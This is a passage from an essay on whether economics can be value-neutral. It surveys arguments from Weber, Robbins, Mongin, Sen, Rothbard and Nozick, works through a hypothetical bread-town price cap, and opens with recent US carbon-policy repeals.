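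A partial repeal of the carbon standards for power plants followed, and the GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed it in *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards* on 1 October. In November, a second article in the Resources for the Future series estimated that the vehicle and power-plant repeals would cause about $780 billion of harm through death and disease from air pollution. That harm is separate from any effect on the climate, so an analyst who valued carbon at zero would still have to account for it.

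Zycher (2026), in *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation*, reports that the administration also announced in the last week of October that it would rescind the 2024 limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production. The agency appears to have prepared its 2023 estimates for those limits. It put the harm from a tonne of methane emitted in 2030 at $1,900, $2,400 or $3,200, depending on the discount rate.

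## Whether policy science can be neutral about values

An economist who calculates a price for carbon can state the discount rate she used, so that readers who disagree with it can try another. Economists have argued for more than a century about whether they can separate all their value judgements from their findings in this way. If they can't, some findings about prices include a judgement about what prices ought to do.

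### Ends taken as given

In the early 1900s the German sociologist Max Weber quarrelled with the economist Gustav Schmoller, who thought that social problems had better and worse solutions and that economists could help find the better ones. Reiss (2013), in *Struggling Over the Soul of Economics*, recounts that Weber accepted that values guide scholars' work, because society is too complicated to describe completely and they must study what seems important to them. But Weber distinguished finding something important from approving of it, remarking that prostitution is as much a cultural phenomenon as religion or money. He thought a social scientist could say how to reach a given goal, but not whether it was worth reaching.

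Lionel Robbins brought this view into English-speaking economics in 1932. He also argued that there is no scientific way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. He later illustrated the point with a story about an official in India who tried to explain utilitarianism to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin answered that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins disliked this answer but knew of no experiment that could refute it. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, but he called this an ethical assumption. If he was right, a government can't learn from science whether a pound does more good in a poor household than in a rich one, or the same good in both.

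The American economist Murray Rothbard thought that even with Robbins's assumption, an adviser could settle little. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, Rothbard (1956) imagines two changes that each benefit 99 per cent of people and harm the other 1 per cent, with about the same effect on total satisfaction. One ends a subsidy to the 1 per cent, and the other enslaves them. Most people would judge the two very differently, and comparing satisfactions cannot explain why.

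Robbins concluded that economics and ethics must stay apart, partly because of Hume's law, the principle that no "ought" follows from facts alone. The French economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin (2008) replies in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics* that it is still logically valid for an economist to start with both facts and an "ought". She can assume that "we should try to maintain full employment" and work out what follows.

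Mongin also doubts that economists take ends as given. Robbins's example was Robinson Crusoe, who wants wood for a fence and for fires but doesn't have enough for both. Say he has ten logs, and a good fence and a winter of good fires would each take eight. An adviser who knows only his two ends can list the possible combinations, but to recommend one she must know how much warmth he would give up for a better fence. She could ask Crusoe, but a town has no single person to ask, so an adviser who fills in the trade-off for the town makes a value judgement. The same happens when a politician asks only for a better tax system that balances the budget.

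In *How Could Ethics Matter to Economics?*, Hausman and McPherson make a similar point against comparing economists to engineers. They cite the economist Fritz Machlup, who observed that governments rarely give their advisers a clearly stated technical problem. When Bulgaria and Latvia were leaving communism, their ministers could hardly have given foreign economists a full list of goals and constraints with a precise weight for each, so the economists had to fill the gaps with their own sense of what mattered to people there. Hausman and McPherson conclude that an adviser needs to understand her client's values, though she doesn't have to share them. They suspect engineers are in the same position, since nobody gives the designer of a motorway an exact ranking of safety, beauty and cost.

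In *The Mantle of Science* (1960), Rothbard argued that a man who knowingly advises a gang on how to crack safes endorses safe-cracking, and that an economist who helps a central bank run smoothly endorses the central bank. He seems right that the gang's adviser shares the blame for the robbery. But "this drill opens that safe" is a descriptive statement whether he says it to a burglar or to the safe's manufacturer. An adviser can do wrong by choosing to help someone, even if she tells them only facts.

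### Whether better predictions would end the argument

Milton Friedman was optimistic that economics could be neutral about values. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), he suggested that most disagreements about economic policy among disinterested citizens came from different predictions, which economists could hope to settle. His example was the minimum wage. He thought supporters and opponents both wanted workers to earn a decent living but disagreed about whether a legal minimum would help them or put them out of work. He did not expect economists to settle differences over basic values, about which "men can ultimately only fight".

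The experiment by Elias, Lacetera and Macis on sudden price rises gives a rough test of this idea, because it gave some people the same predictions. The predictions cut support for a price cap from 79 to 57 per cent. This moved the public closer to most economists, as Friedman would have hoped. But it also left the public more evenly divided, so in that sense giving people the same predictions increased their disagreement about the policy.

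Friedman's work also went beyond prediction. He recommended that central banks increase the money supply at a fixed rate. Mongin points out that Friedman had to weigh the lasting damage from inflation against a temporary rise in employment to defend this rule.

Amartya Sen argued that we can reason about values as well as facts. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), he called a value judgement "basic" for a person if she would hold it in all conceivable circumstances. Most policy judgements aren't basic. Suppose a councillor says that bread ought to sell at whatever price the market sets. We can ask whether she would still say so if the 100 poorest households bought no bread at that price. If she hesitates, her judgement isn't basic, and facts about those households give her a reason to revise it. She may then appeal to a deeper judgement, such as that nobody should go hungry,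 which we can test in the same way.

Sen pointed out that we can show a judgement isn't basic by finding a case in which the person gives it up, but we can never prove that it is basic, because nobody can go through every conceivable case. About a fifth of the Americans in the kidney survey opposed payment at all five numbers of transplants they considered, but some of them might have changed their minds at a sixth. So we can never be sure that two people who disagree can only fight. Sen's point doesn't conflict with Hume's law, since news about hunger changes the councillor's mind only because she already cares about hunger.

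### Values inside the facts

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal thought that neutrality was impossible even in describing an economy. Mongin (2006), in *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics*, quotes his claim that "a disinterested social science has never existed and, for logical reasons, cannot exist". According to Myrdal, a researcher's interests shape her concepts, which shape her conclusions, so she ought to state her value premises.

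Mongin replies that an economist can investigate income inequality in France without thinking it either good or bad. Many of the things economists count, such as tonnes of cement or supermarkets, involve no evaluation. This convincingly answers Myrdal's general claim, but his advice to state value premises is still sound for researchers who have them.

Values might also influence how much evidence is enough, as the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953. Suppose a study gives a 90 per cent probability that a price cap would cause shortages. Whether that is enough to announce that the cap would cause shortages depends on how bad it would be to raise a false alarm or to miss a real shortage. Richard Jeffrey answered in 1956 that the scientist can report the probability and let others decide what to do. This works well for the final number but less well for the many small choices behind it,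 such as which years of data to include, because few readers will ever see them.

To make some predictions about prices, an economist must understand morality but need not make any moral judgement. Hausman and McPherson discuss Richard Titmuss, who in 1971 compared Britain, where all blood for transfusions came from volunteers, with the United States, where hospitals also bought it. The American system had worse shortages, higher costs and more hepatitis. Titmuss argued that the market itself made people less willing to give. A donor may feel that he is giving somebody life, but his gift may seem worth $50 if anyone can buy a pint of blood for that price.

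Kenneth Arrow found this puzzling, because a market in blood adds an option and leaves people as free to donate as before. Hausman and McPherson don't know whether Titmuss was right about the cause, but they argue that an economist can't assess his explanation without understanding what donors think they are doing. She can understand what donors think, though, and predict the effect of a price, without deciding whether people ought to give blood.

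### Words that describe and evaluate

Mongin imagines asking economists which of three statements are value judgements. Nearly all would classify "the more equal the income distribution, the more just it is" as a value judgement. Most would not classify the statement that wealth is less equally distributed than income, by a standard statistical measure, as one. They would disagree with each other about how to classify "people with less than $5 a day are living in a state of poverty".

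Philosophers call words like "poverty" thick because they both describe and evaluate. Hilary Putnam made them central to his case against a sharp division between facts and values in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). If we call a teacher cruel, we describe how he treats children and also condemn it. Putnam thought that someone who didn't understand the condemnation could not reliably identify cruel acts, so we can't remove the evaluation and keep a neutral description. On this view, economists' talk of welfare and efficiency also combines description with evaluation.

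Kominers and Dworczak define "gouging" by a price's effect on total utility, which makes the term precise enough to use in a proof. But they applied it to prices that reduce total utility, rather than to some other group of high prices, because they think reducing total utility is bad.

In *What Do Economists Analyze and Why: Values or Facts?* (2005), the economist Partha Dasgupta replied to Putnam that economists had worked out the ethical foundations of their subject decades earlier. He argued that in professional debates about policy, they mostly write as if they agree on values and disagree about facts. He thought they seldom discuss ethics for this reason, not because they believe it is meaningless. This may well describe most papers on, say, the effects of rent control, but it doesn't describe the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus over discount rates. Dasgupta himself soon argued that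 Stern's case for urgent action on climate change rested more on Stern's views about fairness between generations than on new facts about the climate.

Even if Dasgupta is right about what economists dispute, agreement on values doesn't make a subject neutral. If every economist measured success by surplus, their debates would be entirely about facts, but their recommendations would still depend on a value premise.

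Researchers can avoid many thick words by being more specific. For example, a researcher can write that the 100 poorest households bought no bread at a price of 2, instead of writing that bread is unaffordable. Readers can then decide whether that is acceptable. But the researcher still has to choose which facts to put in her summary, and she will probably choose the ones she thinks matter.

### Mongin's middle position

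Mongin distinguishes four answers to the question of neutrality:

| Position | Should economists make value judgements in their work? | Can they keep them apart from the facts? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong neutrality | No | Yes | Robbins |
| Weak neutrality | Sometimes | Yes, because they are few and easy to find | Bergson and Samuelson |
| Weak non-neutrality | Sometimes | Often, but not always | Mongin |
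| Strong non-neutrality | Always | No | Myrdal |

Most welfare economists accept weak neutrality. They define a Pareto improvement by people's preferences, which is a descriptive matter, and then add a separate judgement that such changes are good. A reader can accept the definition and reject the judgement. Mongin complains that much of economics doesn't separate description from judgement this clearly.

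His first argument concerns thick words. One economist says that people with enough food, basic schooling and health care aren't poor. Another says that they are poor if they can afford nothing more. The two economists agree about what these people have, so more data on that won't settle their dispute. They disagree because they have different views of how bad it is to have only the necessities.

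Mongin's other main argument is about describing somebody else's values. Weber thought that a scholar could set out the values of a typical trade unionist without endorsing them. But real trade unionists' statements may be inconsistent or incomplete. To get a coherent set of values, the scholar has to drop some statements and add others. She can use logic to show that two statements conflict but not to decide which to drop, so she may well keep the one she agrees with. Researchers face this problem when they try to state the public's theory of fair prices. Most Canadians condemned a wage cut but accepted a pay rise that, after inflation, left workers about as much worse off. Anyone who turns these answers into a consistent theory has to decide which to treat as a mistake.

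Mathematical work can also contain value judgements. Doligalski and his colleagues list the conditions for leaving markets alone, and the one about how much people gain from an extra pound looks factual but is partly ethical. They make few value judgements, as weak neutrality requires, but this one is not easy to spot.

Mongin ends up with a moderate position. He thinks a large part of economics is purely descriptive and another part is openly normative, with a buffer zone between them. A forecast of how many loaves bakers will sell is descriptive, "bread ought to be cheap" is normative, and "bread is unaffordable" falls in the buffer zone.

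### Value-free arguments for free markets

Several Austrian-school economists have held both that economics is free of value judgements and that it supports free markets. Mises tried to reconcile these claims by appealing to the ends people already have. In *Human Action*, he wrote that an economist who calls minimum wages a bad policy means only that their effects are "contrary to the purpose of those who recommend their application". The bread town's price cap without a ration card would have been a bad policy in this sense.

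Gunning (2005), in *How to be a Value-Free Advocate of Laissez Faire*, defends Mises, arguing that economists can compare whole systems by how far each lets people achieve their "non-ascetic ends", and can favour free markets if they do best. This advice is conditional, since it is addressed to people who want what markets are good at providing. Someone must also decide which ends count. A monk who thinks that people already own too much, or an egalitarian who would accept less bread if everyone had the same amount, could reject the advice without being confused about economics.

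Rothbard admired Mises but rejected this argument. In *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, he pointed out that politicians may favour price controls because they love power or want jobs to give their friends. They can fully understand the effects and still want the controls. So can people with better motives. Angus Deaton, for example, accepted that a ban on price gouging would be inefficient but supported it on distributional grounds.

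A similar objection applies to Mises's claim that socialist planners can't calculate. Reason's *Values and Economic Science* argues that this is a reason to reject socialism only if it is wrong to run an economy in a way that fails to meet people's needs. Hardly anyone would deny that premise, but it is still a moral one.

#### Rothbard's argument from exchange

Rothbard wanted an argument that didn't depend on anybody's further aims. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, he reasoned roughly as follows:

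1. When two people trade voluntarily, each shows by doing so that they expect to benefit.
2. The free market is the sum of all voluntary trades, so it benefits everyone who takes part.
3. When a government forbids or compels a trade, at least one person loses.
4. Nobody can scientifically compare that loss with what others gain.
5. Therefore the free market always increases "social utility", and no act of government can.

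He claimed to have reached this conclusion "without engaging in any ethical judgment whatever".

Rothbard's conclusion that government interference can never raise social utility doesn't follow. If nobody can compare gains with losses, economists can't tell whether a price cap raises or lowers social utility. Rothbard says this himself about a forbidden trade. By his standard, economists also couldn't call the repeal of an existing cap an improvement, because repeal would hurt the officials who enforce the cap and the customers who benefit from it.

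People who aren't party to a trade pose another difficulty. Rothbard ignores a man who merely envies other people's bargains, because the man has not shown a preference through action. But people living near a brickworks can't show that they dislike its smoke by buying clean air, since nobody sells clean air. Rothbard could answer that the smoke invades their property, so the brickworks is not trading freely. The argument would then depend on what the neighbours own.

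In *Is the Austrian School Value-Free?*, Slenzok and Dominiak (2023), who are sympathetic to the school, use Rothbard's own definitions to show how far this dependence goes. Rothbard counts an exchange as free unless somebody uses or threatens force against another person's body or rightful property. If a man demands $1,000 for keeping quiet about a neighbour's secret, Rothbard regards the exchange as free because he thinks that nobody owns their reputation. The exchange would be unfree if the man instead threatened to burn down the neighbour's shed.

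Land raises the same problem. According to Rothbard, the first person to work a piece of land owns it permanently, even if they stop using it. On this view, a hungry family that plants wheat on an abandoned field is the aggressor, and any rent it agrees to pay the owner is part of a free market. Somebody who thinks abandoned land returns to the community would say the owner is using threats to collect money for a field that isn't his. The two would agree about what happened, so they can't settle by observation whether the rent is voluntary.

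"Voluntary" can be defined in purely descriptive terms. Thomas Hobbes held that a man acts freely as long as nothing physically prevents him from doing otherwise, even if he acts out of fear. By this definition, a traveller who hands his purse to a robber makes a voluntary exchange, and by Rothbard's first step both benefit. To exclude robbery, Rothbard needs a theory of who has a right to what. Slenzok and Dominiak recommend that Austrian economists openly accept this theory of justice as part of their subject. Other Austrians resist such criticism. Fegley and Israel (2024) defended Rothbard's conclusions about markets and government against an earlier paper that called them false.

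### Rights, desert and the just price

The best-known theory of this kind is Robert Nozick's entitlement theory, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). It holds that people are entitled to what they acquired justly, from nature or by a voluntary transfer from someone who was entitled to it, and that past injustices should be corrected. Nozick asks us to start with any distribution of money we think is just, then imagine that a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, so that he ends up with $250,000. Nozick argues that if the fans were entitled to their quarters, Chamberlain is entitled to the $250,000, however unequal the result.

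On Nozick's view, a baker who owns her bread may charge what she likes for it, whether or not her price is efficient and even if 100 households can't afford a loaf. A follower of Nozick would oppose rationing even if an economist discovered that it would produce more surplus. So on this view, most of the evidence that economists collect about prices is irrelevant to whether those prices are justified.

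Some facts still matter. A historian might show that the baker's grandfather stole the mill, which would weaken her claim to the flour. Nozick also set a limit on ownership that depends on how other people fare. He wrote that the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, even if there used to be others that have dried up. To apply this limit, somebody has to find out how much water is left and what people would have had if nobody had owned it.

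Rights can also support rationing. If every household has a right to enough bread to live on, the amount of surplus is again irrelevant, but whether a price cap would leave the shops empty matters very much. Economists have much more to investigate under this right than under Nozick's.

Another tradition holds that people deserve their market incomes. Hockett and Kreitner (2018), in *Just Prices*, trace it to the American economist John Bates Clark, who argued in 1899 that competition pays each worker the value of what the last worker hired adds to production. If the tenth and last baker hired adds 20 loaves a day, each baker's daily wage will be worth 20 loaves. Clark combined this theory with the principle "to each what he creates" and concluded that workers in competitive markets had no grievance.

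The theory of wages is descriptive, but the principle is a value premise, and the two are less compatible than Clark thought. What the tenth baker adds depends on how well she bakes, but also on how many ovens there are and who owns them. Hockett and Kreitner object that Clark left out landlords, who can collect rent on land that nobody created. Reiss makes a similar point against the economist Gregory Mankiw, who defended just deserts in 2010. Incomes usually result from bargaining, and a worker with no savings and no other offer will accept less for the same contribution.

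Hayek gave up the appeal to desert. He held that market incomes are neither just nor unjust, since nobody decides them and luck plays a part. He defended the market because it makes people better off, so his case again depends on evidence about consequences. Hockett and Kreitner reply that people do make the rules under which markets operate and can often foresee the results. If a legislature knows that its property laws will make housing scarce, it can't treat high rents as a natural event outside its control.

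#### From Aquinas to the present

Medieval writers judged prices one sale at a time. Thomas Aquinas, writing around 1270, held that it was wrong to sell a thing for more than it was worth. A seller who would badly miss the thing could charge more to make up for his own loss, but not merely because the buyer badly needed it. Canadians drew much the same distinction when they accepted the higher price for lettuce and condemned the higher price for snow shovels.

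The just price could be high. Aquinas considered a merchant who brings grain to a hungry town and knows that more is on its way. He thought the merchant could justly sell at the current price without mentioning this, although it would be more virtuous to tell people. The historian Raymond de Roover argued in 1958 that most medieval scholars took the just price to be the ordinary market price, as long as there was no fraud or monopoly, and that they let the authorities fix prices when necessary. To judge whether a price was just, they looked at how sellers had behaved, not at the total surplus.

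Hockett and Kreitner want to revive the question by asking whether the rules that produce prices are just, rather than what each good is truly worth. Economists would still have a large job, because somebody has to work out how a change in property law or financial regulation would alter prices. But judging the rules also requires a standard of justice, and studying their effects won't provide one.

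### Advice under several premises

An adviser who can't be neutral about everything can still leave the decision to policymakers. Ottmar Edenhofer and Martin Kowarsch proposed in 2015 that advisers should work like mapmakers, laying out several policy options, with the costs and side effects of each, for policymakers to choose from. Policymakers might also revise their goals after seeing what an option would lead to, as Sen would expect.

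For the bread town, the map might compare the free price, the cap with a ration card, and a cash grant to the poorest households. The free price yields 1,000 loaves and leaves 100 households without bread. The cap yields 700 loaves, one for each household. Suppose the grant would cost taxpayers 210 a day, every household would buy bread, and the bakers would bake 1,050 loaves. The adviser could then give the council this table:

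| If the council believes that ... | it should choose ... | unless it turns out that ... |
|---|---|---|
| the town should have as much bread as possible | the cash grant | the grant would yield fewer than 1,000 loaves |
| the town should have as much bread as possible without new taxes | the free price | bakers would bake more than 1,000 loaves under the cap |
| every household should have bread, without new taxes | the cap and ration card | bakers would bake fewer than 700 loaves under the cap |
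| nobody may limit what owners charge or tax them to help others | the free price | the bakers have no right to the bread |

The council can make its choice in public and answer for it at the next election. Its members can also use the right-hand column to see which research would be worth paying for. For example, someone who holds the last of these beliefs has no use for a better forecast of how many loaves the bakers will bake.

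Critics can fairly say that such a table hides some of the adviser's choices. She included three policies but left out a bakery owned by the town. She counted loaves and taxes, but not the time people spend collecting ration cards or the embarrassment of using one. Her four beliefs look equally respectable, though some may be much easier to defend than others. She could reduce these problems by first asking the households and bakers what to include, as Alexandrova recommends for studies of wellbeing, but she would still have to decide whom to ask.

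An accountable body also answers only to some people. The British government's Green Book leaves out benefits to a farmer in Kenya, who can't vote in Britain. Neither can anybody who will be born in 2100. An adviser can add a row to her table for people like them, but they can't vote out a government that ignores it.

Politicians may also use a number to avoid defending their choices. A project's ratio of benefits to costs depends on how somebody valued time, lives and distant benefits, but a project with a ratio of two to one can look as if it has passed a scientific test. After a 2025 review, the British Treasury announced that the Green Book would make clear that projects don't have to reach any particular ratio. It also promised to publish the business cases for major projects, which should let outsiders see more of the assumptions.

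American carbon policy moved in the opposite direction the same year, when the White House told agencies to stop putting a money value on emissions. An elected president is accountable for that decision, but voters who want to judge the resulting rules will no longer see results at three discount rates side by side.
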